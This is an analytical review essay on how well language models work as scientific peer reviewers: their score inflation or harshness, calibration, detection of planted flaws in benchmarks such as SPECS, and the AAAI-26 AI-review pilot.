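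Agreeableness and thoroughness would cause different faults. An agreeable reviewer praises weak papers and criticises little, as GPT-4o did in the study by Li and colleagues. A thorough reviewer lists every problem without saying which ones matter, and the long lists from GPT-5 and Gemma are closer to this. The change between older and newer models could mean that developers now reward thoroughness more than agreeableness, but this cannot be confirmed from these studies because the models differ in many other ways.

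Preference training does not make every model lenient. In *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, people and models graded AI-generated answers about global health. The odds ratio for giving a higher grade than people did was 5.81 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, where 1 means no difference. It was 0.88 for Claude and 0.33 for GPT-5, which was much harsher than the human graders. Most of the other models were more lenient than people, but the results for Claude and GPT-5 suggest that agreeableness is avoidable.

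A direct test would have the same model review the same papers before and after preference training. The nearest evidence comes from Khan and colleagues, who found that two models built on the same version of Llama had markedly different source preferences after different further training. But one of them was trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, so the comparison shows that later training can change a model's preferences, but not that human ratings make it agreeable.

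### Instructions that ask for every aspect

A review form could produce the same result even if the model had no fault. If a prompt asks for comments on novelty, soundness, clarity and significance, the model has to comment on all four to follow the instructions, even if it has only a minor remark to make on one of them. If the form is the cause, a different form should produce a different review.

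Instructions can apparently control the length and form of a review more easily than its priorities. The two Llama models that Shin and colleagues tested wrote about as many points as their template had blanks. The expert prompt that Yang and colleagues gave Gemma made its list of weaknesses much shorter, but raised the share of high-level ones only slightly. Dividing the work into stages, as the AAAI-26 conference did, changes more than the wording of one prompt and may have a larger effect.

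### Thin knowledge of a subfield

A model may know a field in general but not the standards of a small subfield. Specialists know which comparison everyone expects and which dataset nobody trusts anymore, but they may never have written this down. A model with only general knowledge would fall back on safe comments, so its reviews should be worse in small subfields than in large ones, even with a search tool.

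Khan and colleagues provide indirect evidence. When models recommended readings, they chose papers attributed to the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 96% of comparisons on health but only 19% on computer vision, so they clearly associated the journal with medicine. Yet for papers on computational linguistics, they ranked *Symmetry*, a journal of physics and mathematics, above WMT, a machine translation conference that specialises in that field. Khan and colleagues suggest that the models may have limited information about some venues or may favour apparent prestige.

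The generic comments that Du and colleagues found in generated reviews also fit this explanation. But knowing a conference's reputation is different from knowing how to evaluate its papers, and caution could also come from preference training. A stronger test would compare the same model's criticisms across large and small subfields, with specialists judging each criticism.

### Ability that models do not use by default

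All of these explanations are compatible with a more optimistic view, that models can judge but usually don't unless something prompts them to. If so, it should be possible to improve their verdicts without giving them new knowledge.

Some results support this by showing that models already had what they needed to respond differently. Gemini 2.5 Flash found misinformed arguments much more reliably when Ryu and colleagues had it check each premise separately. Liao and Cao found that a prompt written to counter the influence of the outlet's name reduced it even more than changing the model's internal activity did.

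In another attempt, Khan and colleagues told models to disregard the source when choosing articles, but the instruction had little effect. The two studies used different models and tasks, so their results may not actually conflict, but together they show that a simple request does not reliably fix the problem.

Reducing a bias does not necessarily improve judgement. Most of what Qwen had learned about the outlets was correct, as Liao and Cao point out, so a model that ignored the outlet's name might make more mistakes. Qwen did overrate the *Daily Mail*, which Media Bias/Fact Check gives a low rating, and a good correction would fix that error without discarding what Qwen had right. Similarly, in peer review, a prompt that makes a model harsher will lower the scores of good papers as well as weak ones. We can conclude that the model is judging only if its verdict changes when a paper's merits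 change and stays the same when only the wording does.

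## Verdicts tested with rewritten papers and planted flaws

*Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) compared the generated scores of papers before and after models rewrote them. Two preprints from October 2026 planted flaws in published research. The best model in one found 60.5% of the flaws, and the best in the other found at least 96%.

### How similar generated reviews are

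Baumann and colleagues first compared human and generated reviews. They used all 75,800 reviews from ICLR 2026, of which a detection program had classified 21% as fully AI-generated. They also had GPT-5.1 and a Claude model review 60 randomly chosen papers from the conference. They compared pairs of reviews using cosine similarity, which has a maximum of 1.

| | Human reviews | Generated reviews |
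|---|---|---|
| Reviews of the same paper | 0.811 | 0.882 |
| Reviews of different papers | 0.470 | 0.646 (GPT-5.1), 0.553 (Claude) |

Generated reviews of different papers resemble each other partly because models reuse general questions. The phrase "how does the method handle" appeared in Claude's reviews of 21.7% of the papers, while the most common phrases in human reviews appeared in fewer than 1%.

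The gap was much smaller among the reviews that ICLR actually received, where the similarity across papers was 0.486 for AI-generated reviews and 0.467 for the rest. The AI-generated reviews probably came from many models and prompts, and some of the rest may also have had AI help. The larger gap is a better guide to what would happen if a conference used one system to review every paper.

Cosine similarity can't separate shared opinions from shared phrasing, so *Twice-Told Critiques* (2026) compares individual critiques. It finds that two reviews of the same paper share more critiques if a detector flags both as LLM text. The study cautions that critiques in the same style may be easier to match, and that the detector may flag reviews by people who tend to raise common points. Kim and colleagues found a similar overlap among AI reviewers of *Nature*-family papers.

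Agreement isn't a fault in itself, since every good reviewer should mention a paper's fatal flaw. In Baumann and colleagues' study, the models' scores correlated at 0.49 with each other. That is similar to the correlation of about 0.46 between two human reviewers implied by the variances that Cortes and Lawrence calculated for NeurIPS 2014 (1.28 out of 2.79). But the models' scores correlated at only 0.15 with the human reviewers' scores, so the models mostly agreed about something other than what people had based their scores on.

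Baumann and colleagues also tested how well scores predicted ICLR's decisions on 8,015 papers with both human and AI-generated reviews. They measured this with the AUC, the chance that a random accepted paper has a higher score than a random rejected one, so guessing gives 0.5. The AUC was 0.822 for the average human score and 0.710 for the average AI score. Part of this gap may arise because most of these papers probably had more human scores than AI ones, and an average of more scores is more reliable.

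### Scores after a rewrite

For the rewriting test, Baumann and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 or GPT-5.4 a paper's source file and a generated review of the paper, and asked in a single prompt for a better version. Nobody checked the result or ran new experiments. GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 then reviewed the new version. Four prompts, two rewriting models and three reviewers made 24 combinations, each tested on the same 60 papers.

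The scores rose by an average of 0.45 points on a 1-to-10 scale, at a cost of about $0.25 per paper. The GPT reviewers tended to raise their scores more than Claude did, which fits earlier findings that models prefer text from their own family.

Baumann and colleagues conclude that authors can easily game generated reviews through changes in style. But the rewriting model had seen the review, so it could respond to specific complaints. Some of its edits also went beyond style and added interpretations that the experiments did not support. A reviewer that rewards such additions has failed to check the content, which is a serious fault but not the same as being swayed by style.

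*Style over Substance?* better isolates the effect of wording. Claude Opus 5 wrote a confident and a hesitant version of each of 504 ICLR 2026 papers, under instructions to keep the claims and evidence the same. Six models then scored both versions from 1 to 10. In the table, a paper counts as accepted if it scores above 4.5.

| Reviewer | Average score, confident version | Average score, hesitant version | Only confident version accepted | Only hesitant version accepted |
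|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 3.6 | 3.5 | 5.6% | 1.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.6 | 4.2 | 21.0% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 4.7 | 4.5 | 15.1% | 10.1% |
| GLM4.7 | 6.1 | 5.3 | 19.6% | 7.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 7.2 | 6.7 | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3 VL | 8.0 | 7.7 | 0.2% | 0.0% |

All six models preferred the confident versions. The effect on decisions was largest for Claude Sonnet 4.6. For about a fifth of the papers, it accepted only the confident version. Gemma and Qwen changed few decisions only because they accepted nearly everything. Gemini changed many decisions in both directions, but this is partly noise, since its repeated scores for the same paper had a standard deviation of 1.24 points.

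Most of the effect seems to come from a penalty for hesitation. The hesitant versions contained 13.6 hedging expressions per 1,000 words, compared with 1.5 in the original papers and 0.8 in the confident versions. All six models scored the hesitant versions significantly below the originals, but only GPT-5.5 and Gemma scored the confident ones significantly above them. Human reviewers might also penalize heavy hedging, because it can suggest that authors doubt their own evidence.

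This also makes it less likely that style alone explains the gains Baumann and colleagues measured from rewriting. Their rewritten papers contained more emphatic words such as "robust", but also more hedging words such as "may", which should have lowered the scores.

Other changes that should not matter had little effect. In *Style over Substance?*, versions with features of native and non-native English received nearly identical average scores. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (Alharbi, 2026) gave two open models 165 ICLR 2026 submissions without author names, with prestigious affiliations or with less prestigious ones, and found no effect on the scores. But a verdict can be stable because the reviewer barely reads the paper, and these two models found only 12.1% of the verified errors. Adding one sentence that told them to verify the paper raised this to 22.2%.

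### Planted flaws in 200 journal articles

In *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, Hamroun (2026) tested whether models notice when a paper gets worse. The study covers 200 articles published in 2026 in 20 general-science, life-science and medical journals, including *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*. Two proprietary and two open models each reviewed every article. Of the 800 reviews, 605 (75.6%) recommended major revision or rejection. The share ranged from 17.5% for the mildest model to 100% for the harshest. Hamroun also planted one field-specific methodological or statistical flaw in each article. The models found between 17.0% and 60.5% of these flaws.

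Hamroun describes the results as low sensitivity and low specificity. Sensitivity is the share of real flaws that a model detects. The best model found 121 of the 200 planted flaws (60.5%), and the worst found 34. Specificity is the share of sound articles that a model correctly clears. If all 200 original articles were sound, the most lenient model cleared 165 (82.5%) and the harshest cleared none. Across all four models, 195 of the 800 verdicts cleared the article (24.4%).

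A reviewer needs both, because objections to every paper say nothing about which ones are flawed.

The two figures also aren't quite comparable, because the specificity is based on the models' recommendations and the sensitivity on whether they found a particular flaw. If a recommendation of major revision counted as detecting the flaw, a model that gave it to every article would have a sensitivity of 100%. A better comparison would use the same output for both, for example by measuring how much more often a model rejects an article after someone has introduced a flaw.

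### Does publication prove that an article was sound?

The specificity figures assume that none of the original articles needed a major revision, but publication is weak evidence of that. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) describes a dataset of 91 author-confirmed errors in 83 published papers. In a trial described by *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), 203 human reviewers caught only about a third of ten major errors, and 68% overlooked that the conclusions did not follow from the results. The invented hospital paper has the same kind of flaw, and journals presumably publish some papers like it.

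Major revision is also a common step on the way to publication, and a demanding reviewer can nearly always think of another experiment. A harsh recommendation may therefore rest on a correct criticism that the reviewer takes too seriously. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (2026) describes cases where a system called AIPR gave low scores to papers that a conference had selected for talks. It objected, for example, that a theoretical claim went further than the proof. Human reviewers had often raised the same concerns but decided that the contribution outweighed them, so the system's weakness in these cases was in judging how much the concerns mattered.

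Models also raise objections without good grounds. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026), researchers asked three open models whether published articles contained "clear errors". Gemma 3 27B answered yes for almost all of them. The researchers checked 30 articles and found only two in which the alleged error was plausible, and could not be sure about either.

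Hamroun's results reflect badly on the models even if many of the articles did need more work. The mildest model objected to 35 articles and the harshest to all 200, so at least one of them must have been wrong about each of the 165 articles they disagreed on.

### Errors in reports of clinical trials

In a medRxiv preprint from the same month, Brian and colleagues found much higher detection rates. According to a Polish news report, Geekweek Interia's *AI sprawdziła badania medyczne. Ludzie przestali być potrzebni?*, 15 models found between 53% and 96% of the errors planted in reports of clinical trials, while human reviewers had found 27%. Claude Opus 5.5 did best.

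The human figure comes from a 2008 study in which 607 reviewers assessed three reports without knowing that they contained deliberate errors. The models reviewed the same reports, which may have been in their training data. Brian and colleagues therefore added a second set of trials, published in 2026, with the same 14 types of error. Opus 5.5 scored 99% on the newer reports, so its performance did not depend on having memorized the old ones.

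Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 graded the reviews blind against a fixed answer key, according to *Большие языковые модели лучше людей обнаружили методологические ошибки в клинических исследованиях* (Гоменюк, 2026), a report on the Russian science site N+1. A model judge might favour a closely related model such as Opus 5.5, but a fixed key leaves little room for that.

Better models may explain part, but probably not all, of the difference from Hamroun's results. The weakest of the 15 models found 53% of the errors, not far below the 60.5% found by the best of Hamroun's four. The clinical trial errors were probably also easier to find. They included problems with how patients were assigned to groups and with ethical approval, which a reviewer can check in almost any trial. Hamroun's test used flaws specific to each article's field, and finding them may require knowledge that few people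 have written down.

Detection also depends on how serious the flaw is. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) tested twelve systems on 30 preprints in astrophysics and machine learning, with planted errors of four types and three levels of severity. Every capable system found more of the severe errors than of the milder ones. Given the same one-sentence prompt, three leading models differed by about 50 percentage points in the share of errors they found, similar to the spread among Hamroun's models. A longer, structured prompt narrowed this gap by improving the weaker models, so differences in prompts may explain some of the differences between studies.

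The clinical trial study's comparison with people is also less direct than it looks, because the 607 reviewers were doing an ordinary review and had no reason to suspect deliberate errors. Li (2026), in *Is AI review better than human review?*, agrees that AI is good at finding errors but objects that the set-up has little in common with normal reviewing in the life sciences. Still, the difference between 27% and 96% is so large that the strongest current models are very probably better than most human reviewers at finding standard errors in trial reports. That is useful even if they judge a study's importance poorly.

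### Missing information and false alarms

Planted-flaw tests also show which kinds of problems models miss. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and tested whether leading models and two commercial reviewing tools could find them. The best system found 71 errors and the worst found 30. Every system missed the same seven errors, all of which were omissions Litvak had made by deleting information from the papers.

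If the hospital paper omits the share of patients who came back, every remaining sentence can still be correct. To notice the omission, the reviewer has to know that the number should be there and that the 85% accuracy means little without it. Asking a good probing question requires the same knowledge.

*ReviewerGPT?* (2023) tested GPT-4 on 13 short papers, each containing a deliberate error. GPT-4 found the error in seven. The other six papers did not include a complete proof, so GPT-4 would have needed outside knowledge to see that the claim was wrong.

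Litvak's systems together found 93 errors, 22 more than the best one alone. Models can therefore write similar reviews and still find different errors, so an editor can catch more by using several. But combining reviews also combines their false alarms, which Litvak did not measure. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* included unaltered copies of its papers to measure false alarms. SPECS, a planted-flaw benchmark connected with the AAAI-26 conference, also tests detection under controlled conditions.

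False alarms can far outnumber useful criticisms. On the earlier dataset of real published errors, no model tested in 2025 found more than 21.1% of the errors, and at most 6.1% of the errors a model reported matched confirmed ones. At that rate, an editor would have to check about 16 reported errors to find one confirmed error, although some of the others could be real errors that nobody had recorded.

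### From lenient to harsh verdicts

Earlier models scored papers too high. The 2024 models that Du and colleagues tested gave rejected papers far higher scores than human reviewers did. Baumann and colleagues still found inflated scores, averaging 7.3 for GPT and 6.1 for Claude, compared with 4.3 for people.

In *Style over Substance?*, GPT-5.5 gave papers an average score of only about 3.6, although half of them had been accepted. Similarly, three quarters of the reviews in Hamroun's study recommended major revision or rejection for articles in leading journals.

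Some models did change, but the change is far from universal. Qwen3 VL still averaged 8.0, and Hamroun's least critical model objected to fewer than one in five articles. Baumann and colleagues also used a different reviewing system and prompt from *Style over Substance?*, so newer models may not explain the whole change.

The same model can be lenient on one task and harsh on another. Gemma 3 27B gave ICLR papers an average score of about 7, yet it reported "clear errors" in almost every journal article when asked to look for them. Its answers may tend to follow the wording of the question.

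Leniency was much weaker in reviews that people submitted to conferences. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) compared about 9,000 AI-generated and 9,000 human reviews from ICLR 2026 and found that the AI-generated reviews had an average score of 4.43, compared with 4.13 for the human reviews. The gap may be so small because a person who has a model write the text can still choose the score.

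These shifts matter for calibration, which is how closely a reviewer's scores match actual outcomes. If a calibrated reviewer gives each paper in a group a 70% chance of acceptance, about 70% of them will be accepted. A lenient or harsh reviewer is badly calibrated but may still rank papers well. *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026) gives an example from finance. A one-standard-deviation increase in GPT-4o's score was associated with a 44% higher chance that a leading journal would publish the paper. The association came entirely from GPT-4o's ratings of correctness and exposition, and its ratings of originality and significance added nothing.

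Anyone who relies on a model's scores has to recalibrate them whenever the model or the prompt changes. If one model always scores papers three points too high, an editor can subtract three points, but the same correction would turn GPT-5.5's average of 3.6 into 0.6, which is below the bottom of the scale.

*Style over Substance?* did this for Claude Sonnet 4.6 by fitting a curve that turns each score into a probability of acceptance. The Brier score measures the error of such predictions:

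Brier score = average of (predicted probability − outcome)²

Accepted papers are coded as 1 and rejected papers as 0. With equal numbers of each, predicting 50% every time gives a mean squared error of 0.25. The calibrated model's error was 0.215, only slightly lower. Calibration corrects the general level of the model's scores, but it can't improve the ranking of the papers.

Adjusting a model's scores also can't restore distinctions that the model never made. If a model recommends major revision for every article, no adjustment will identify the good ones. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez found a milder version of this problem in three models, which used a narrower part of the scale than people did. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 were fairly close to human reviewers on rejected papers and posters but underrated the papers selected for talks. Raising all their scores by the same amount would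 correct the ratings of the best papers but make the others too high.

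## The AAAI-26 conference, where every paper received an AI review

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) runs one of the largest AI conferences. Researchers submitted more than 30,000 papers to its 2026 conference, AAAI-26, about twice as many as the year before, and the organisers recruited over 28,000 people to review them and oversee the process. They also gave each of the 22,977 papers that entered full review one clearly labelled AI review. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system worked, what authors and reviewers thought of it, and how well it found planted flaws.

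The AI reviews had a limited role. AAAI (2025) announced beforehand that they would not include numerical ratings or replace human reviewers, and that people would make all the decisions. In the first phase, each paper received at least two human reviews and the AI review. Senior committee members read these reviews and decided which papers advanced to the second phase. There, other people reviewed the papers, and authors could respond to every review, including the AI one.

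### How the system wrote a review

The system used GPT-5 at a high reasoning setting. Instead of requesting a whole review at once, it took the model through a series of steps:

1. **Conversion.** The system set all images to the same resolution and used olmOCR, a text-recognition model, to turn the PDF into structured text. GPT-5 received both versions, because it had misread equations and tables in early tests with the PDF alone.
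2. **Story.** GPT-5 examined the problem, the claimed gap in earlier work, the main contribution, and whether the evidence supported it.
3. **Presentation.** It assessed how clear and well organised the paper was.
4. **Evaluations.** It checked the baselines, datasets, metrics and statistics, and could run Python code to do so.
5. **Correctness.** It checked equations, proofs, algorithms, figures and tables, again with Python available.
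6. **Significance.** It searched the web for related work, which it used to assess novelty and look for missing comparisons.
7. **Draft.** It combined its findings into one review with a synopsis, a summary, strengths, weaknesses and references.
8. **Self-critique and revision.** It reread the draft against the paper, flagged unsupported claims and factual problems, and wrote the final version.

Each step had access to the instructions and results of the earlier ones. The story step would be the most likely to find that the invented hospital paper's conclusion does not follow from its result. The significance step would look for earlier programs that predict readmission. In the draft, both points would then share attention with everything the other steps had found, such as the missing blood tests.

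The prompt for the significance step restricted GPT-5 to published work from leading venues and excluded preprints. This protects authors from comparisons with unreviewed work, but in a fast-moving field a recent preprint may be the best evidence that an idea is not new.

The system produced all the reviews in less than 24 hours for less than $1 per paper, which OpenAI covered by donating computing credits. Another model, o4-mini, then screened the reviews for problems such as offensive language or clues to the authors' identities, and people inspected the ones it flagged. Biswas and colleagues also checked the 1,356 citations in a random sample of 100 reviews. They found no invented references and only one error, a real paper listed under the wrong venue.

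### Ratings from authors and committee members

The survey asked authors and committee members to rate their agreement with statements about individual human and AI reviews, such as "This review overemphasized minor issues", on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Of the 5,834 responses, 2,009 were about AI reviews and 3,825 were about human ones.

AI reviews did better on six of the nine criteria. The table shows their five largest advantages and their three disadvantages.

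| Criterion | AI reviews compared with human reviews |
|---|---|
| Identifying technical errors | 0.67 better |
| Raising points the reader had not considered | 0.61 better |
| Suggesting improvements to the presentation | 0.54 better |
| Suggesting improvements to the research design | 0.49 better |
| Thoroughness | 0.48 better |
| Avoiding wrong or unhelpful suggestions | 0.11 worse |
| Avoiding technical errors of its own | 0.22 worse |
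| Not overemphasising minor issues | 0.38 worse |

Neighbouring answers are one point apart, so a difference of 0.67 is like two thirds of the respondents moving from "neutral" to "agree". That is a large difference for a comparison with human experts, but there are several reasons to treat the exact figures with caution.

The survey was optional, anonymous and unpaid, according to the University of Texas at Austin's *Study Details* (2025). Authors sent in only 575 responses about AI reviews, which cover at most 2.5% of the papers. Of the respondents, 57.8% said that before the process began they had expected AI reviews to be useful, while 16.8% had not.

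Respondents also knew which reviews came from a model. This may have raised ratings from people impressed that a program can review a paper at all and lowered ratings from people who object to AI in peer review. The AI reviews may also have benefited from not including a score. A low score from a human reviewer can get a paper rejected, and some authors filled in the survey just after a rejection. Resentment cannot be the whole explanation, though, because AI reviews were rated more thorough than human reviews for both accepted and rejected papers.

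The overall averages also mix authors and committee members in different proportions. Authors gave 65% of the responses about human reviews but only 29% of those about AI reviews. If authors rated every review 0 and committee members rated every review 1, the AI reviews would average 0.71 and the human reviews 0.35, even with no difference in quality. Biswas and colleagues also compared the ratings separately by role and found larger differences among authors than among committee members. The preference for AI reviews on technical matters is therefore probably real, but the combined averages are a poor guide to its size.

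Overall, 53.9% of respondents considered the AI reviews useful and 20.2% did not. Support may be lower among researchers in general. Baumann and colleagues cite a survey in which 56% of ICLR 2025 reviewers did not support official AI-generated reviews. The two results are compatible, because a reviewer can find AI reviews useful and still not want conferences to issue them.

### Complaints about novelty and significance

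Respondents also left 320 usable written comments, which GPT-5.4 sorted by theme. The most common praise was that the AI reviews turned criticisms into concrete advice for revision. The most common complaint was that the reviews judged a paper's novelty, significance and impact poorly. Other complaints included nitpicking, excessive length, factual errors and a shallow understanding of specific research areas.

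One author, who was otherwise enthusiastic, wrote that the review leaned towards "exhaustive checklists rather than contextual prioritization". In the forum thread *AAAI First to Pilots AI-Assisted Peer Review, Stirring Global Academia*, a committee member who had read five of the AI reviews similarly found them thorough but prone to overstating technical problems. One review treated a missing renormalisation step as a flaw, although the authors could have left it out on purpose.

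Committee members had mixed views of the AI reviews. Of those who responded, 49.4% agreed that the AI review had missed points a human would likely have caught, and 14.0% disagreed. But 46.6% also agreed that it had found concerns a human would have struggled to catch, and 21.3% disagreed.

The questionnaire's second question, as transcribed in the forum thread, refers to "high-level concerns", the kind of criticism that models supposedly lack. If the answers are taken literally, nearly half of the committee members who responded credited the AI reviews with such criticism. The answers are weak evidence about high-level criticism in either direction, though, because the questionnaire did not define the term, and a reviewer impressed that the AI had caught a subtle error in a proof might also have agreed.

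13.8% of committee members reported that the AI review had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper, while 55.6% disagreed that it had. A review can identify many real errors without finding one that affects the verdict, which would explain why the AI reviews did well on technical errors but changed few minds. Still, it is hard to say whether 13.8% is low without knowing how often a second human review changes someone's mind. For its 2027 conference, AAAI decided to show reviewers the AI review only after they had submitted their own, which should make such changes easier to measure.

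Part of the weakness may come from the review system's design. According to AAAI's *Overview of the AI Review System*, the system would leave subjective judgements to human reviewers. Its basic instructions were to write a factual, objective review without scores or recommendations. A model that follows these instructions can easily report a wrong equation but has less freedom to call a contribution too small to matter.

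Asking the AAAI-26 system for a verdict might not have helped. *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) describes a study in which six OpenAI models reviewed 137 papers from a 2017 conference on computational linguistics. Four of the models accepted nearly every paper, and GPT-5 and o3 accepted almost two thirds. Verma contrasts this with the conference's acceptance rate of less than 25%. That comparison is only fair if the 137 papers included the usual share of rejected ones, so GPT-5 may have been less lenient than it seems. Still, the four models that accepted nearly every paper were of little use for selecting papers. AAAI avoided this problem by not asking for verdicts, so the pilot can't show whether its system would have reached good ones.

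### Planted flaws and the significance row

Opinions about reviews are weak evidence of what the reviews miss, so Biswas and colleagues also built a benchmark of planted flaws. They called it SPECS after its five types of flaw (story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance), which match the system's five reviewing steps.

GPT-5.4 edited the public source files of 120 AAAI-25 papers to plant one flaw at a time, which produced 783 altered papers. In the hospital paper, a significance flaw might be an added sentence claiming that nobody had tried to predict readmissions before.

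The full system and a model given a single prompt then each reviewed every altered paper. A model judge gave credit only if a review explicitly identified the planted flaw and the judge could quote the relevant passage. Two people checked 40 of the judge's decisions, and both accepted 39.

| Type of flaw | Number planted | Found by one prompt | Found by the dedicated step | Found in the final review |
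|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story | 153 | 35.3% | 66.7% | 67.3% |
| Presentation | 173 | 41.6% | 52.0% | 56.6% |
| Evaluations | 159 | 51.6% | 67.3% | 75.5% |
| Correctness | 144 | 61.1% | 69.4% | 76.4% |
| Significance | 154 | 26.0% | 53.2% | 44.8% |
| All | 783 | 42.9% | 61.4% | 63.9% |

The single prompt was best at finding correctness flaws and worst at finding significance and story flaws, the two types closest to high-level criticism. This fits the usual complaint that generated reviews are weak at such criticism. The full system found more flaws of every type, and its largest gain was on story flaws, where detection nearly doubled.

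Significance is the only flaw type for which the final review did worse than the dedicated step. Of the 154 significance flaws, the single prompt found 40, the dedicated step found 82, and the final review mentioned 69. The review that an author would have read therefore left out at least 13 flaws that GPT-5 had already found. The number could be higher, because the final review may have included some flaws that only the other steps caught. Combining the steps helped for the other four types. For example, the evaluations step found 107 flaws, and the final review mentioned 120.

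Biswas and colleagues did not score the draft or the self-critique separately, so we don't know where the 13 flaws disappeared. The model may have left some out when it combined the results of five steps into the draft, because a doubt about a paper's importance seemed less concrete than a wrong equation. The self-critique could also have removed some, because it looked for unsupported claims by comparing the draft with the paper, and the evidence that an idea is old is in other papers. The final review may also have mentioned some of the flaws, but too vaguely for the judge to give credit.

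The system may have been right to leave some of them out. Two people independently examined 35 of the planted flaws and agreed that 22 were real errors that a reviewer should raise, including only 3 of the 7 about significance. If the same share held for all 154 significance flaws, only 66 would be worth raising, and a reviewer would be right to omit the rest. But seven cases are far too few to estimate that share, which could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 82%. The drop from 82 to 69 shows that the system discards some of its findings about significance, but not whether it discards important ones.

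SPECS also does not measure false alarms on unaltered papers, as *Auditing AI peer reviewers* notes in its comparison of benchmarks. Another limit is that the significance step could search the web and might have found the original version of a paper, which would have made a planted claim easy to spot.

### How far better prompting can go

The dedicated step found twice as many significance flaws as the single prompt, though it still missed 72 of the 154. This supports the view that models can do more high-level criticism than they do by default. The result is more encouraging than the one for Gemma, where an expert prompt only slightly raised the share of high-level weaknesses among those it identified.

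It is not clear how much of the improvement came from asking about significance separately, because the dedicated step also had a search tool and the results of four earlier steps. Each step was better than the others at finding its own type of flaw, which suggests that the specific instructions mattered, but the steps also differed in their tools.

The gain also depends on how good the single prompt was. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* compares several ways of using current models, including SKEPTHICAL, a system with separate modules for citations, mathematics, numbers and general issues.

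| Reviewer | Planted errors found, astrophysics | Planted errors found, machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, one-sentence prompt | 60.5% | 63.9% |
| GPT-5.5, concise but structured prompt | 68.9% | 76.1% |
| SKEPTHICAL | 70.6% | 76.7% |

A good single prompt recovered nearly all of the more complicated system's advantage. Biswas and colleagues withheld their exact prompts so that authors could not tailor papers to them, which makes it hard to know whether a better single prompt would have come equally close to the AAAI system. However, *Auditing AI peer reviewers* leaves out novelty and significance, where separate steps may matter more.

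A separate step can force a model to do work it would otherwise skip. In the same study, the coding agent Claude Code could download the papers that a submission cited but never did. SKEPTHICAL had to read them, and it found 46.7% of the planted citation errors in astrophysics, compared with 26.7% for Claude Code with the same detailed instructions. SKEPTHICAL had no such advantage in machine learning, possibly because the models already knew the literature. When a model assesses novelty, a compulsory search should therefore help most in fields it knows less well.

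The choice of model can matter more than the number of steps in the review. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAIReview, a University of Chicago system that reviews one passage at a time while keeping a running summary of the paper. GPT-5.5 found 59.8% of the planted errors with a single prompt and 71.6% with OpenAIReview. The much smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite found 14.7% with a single prompt and 33.0% with OpenAIReview, still far fewer than GPT-5.5 found with a single prompt.

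These figures cover errors in mathematics, claims, reasoning and experiments. For high-level criticism, Nguyen and colleagues compared human reviews of 70 ICLR and NeurIPS papers with comments from three AI systems. People wrote 39% of all the comments but 80% of those about the paper as a whole, such as doubts about its novelty. This probably exaggerates the difference, because the comparison used the systems' comments on particular passages and left out their overall feedback, where criticism of a whole paper would normally go.

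Two of the systems Nguyen and colleagues tested, 'coarse and Reviewer3, give authors only the five to ten comments they consider most important. With most models, both found fewer planted errors than a single prompt did. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, for example, 'coarse found 20.7% and the single prompt 31.0%. The researchers think this is because the two systems prioritise instead of listing everything. They also point out that counting the errors found may undervalue such systems. A reviewer with space for only five comments might be right to ignore an altered subscript.

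This makes the excessive length of the AAAI reviews harder to fix, although Biswas and colleagues consider it straightforward to limit. A shorter review is only better if the system cuts the least important points. If it dropped findings about significance when it had plenty of space, a strict limit could remove even more of them.

In the prompts they describe, Biswas and colleagues never ask GPT-5 to rank the problems by how much they should affect the decision. Adding this step before the draft would be simple. To test it, researchers would need experts to identify which planted significance flaws are serious, then check whether the final review keeps those and omits the trivial ones.

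## Scientists grade 2,960 criticisms of Nature-family papers

Kim and colleagues had experts grade reviews one criticism at a time, whereas the AAAI-26 survey asked authors and committee members about whole reviews. Forty-five scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 review items about 82 papers, 73 of them from *Nature Communications* and the rest from *Nature* and its other sister journals. The papers cover the physical, biological and health sciences, so the study also tests whether findings from machine learning conferences hold in other fields.

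Some of the criticisms came from the journals' reviewers. The rest came from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, working as agents that could open supplementary files, run the authors' code and search the web. The models read preprints posted before peer review, so later revisions could not hide any problems. Kim and colleagues blocked the publishers' websites, but the models may still have seen the published papers or reviews during training.

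The prompt limited the models to five criticisms, with the most important first. They were to include only significant problems, even if that meant listing fewer than five or none. The human reviewers had no such limit, and their reviews averaged 8.8 items, compared with 4.2 for the models.

### Three ratings in a fixed order

The scientists rated papers in their own subfields and answered up to three questions about each item:

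1. Is the main point correct and clearly stated? Any slight doubt counted as a no, and the rating ended there.
2. Is it significant? A criticism scored 2 if it would help improve the paper, 1 if it was minor but worth keeping, such as a typo, and 0 if the review would be better without it. A score of 0 also ended the rating.
3. Does the reviewer give enough evidence?

An item passed all three ratings only if it was correct, scored 2 for significance and had enough evidence.

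One item that passed came from Gemini's review of a paper about a wireless health-monitoring patch. According to the paper, the patch's motion sensor took up to 800 readings per second, enough to analyse vibrations of up to 400 cycles per second. But the program submitted with the paper paused for half a second in each loop, which allowed only about two readings per second.

Two scientists independently rated this criticism correct and significant. One commented that if the code is right, "basically the core data reported in this paper is wrong". According to a note in the code, the delay kept the port from clogging, so this scientist suspected that the authors had taken their measurements through a wire. Both scientists also accepted the evidence, which was the authors' claim and the lines of code that contradict it. Some doubt remains, because the authors may have used a different program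 in their experiments.

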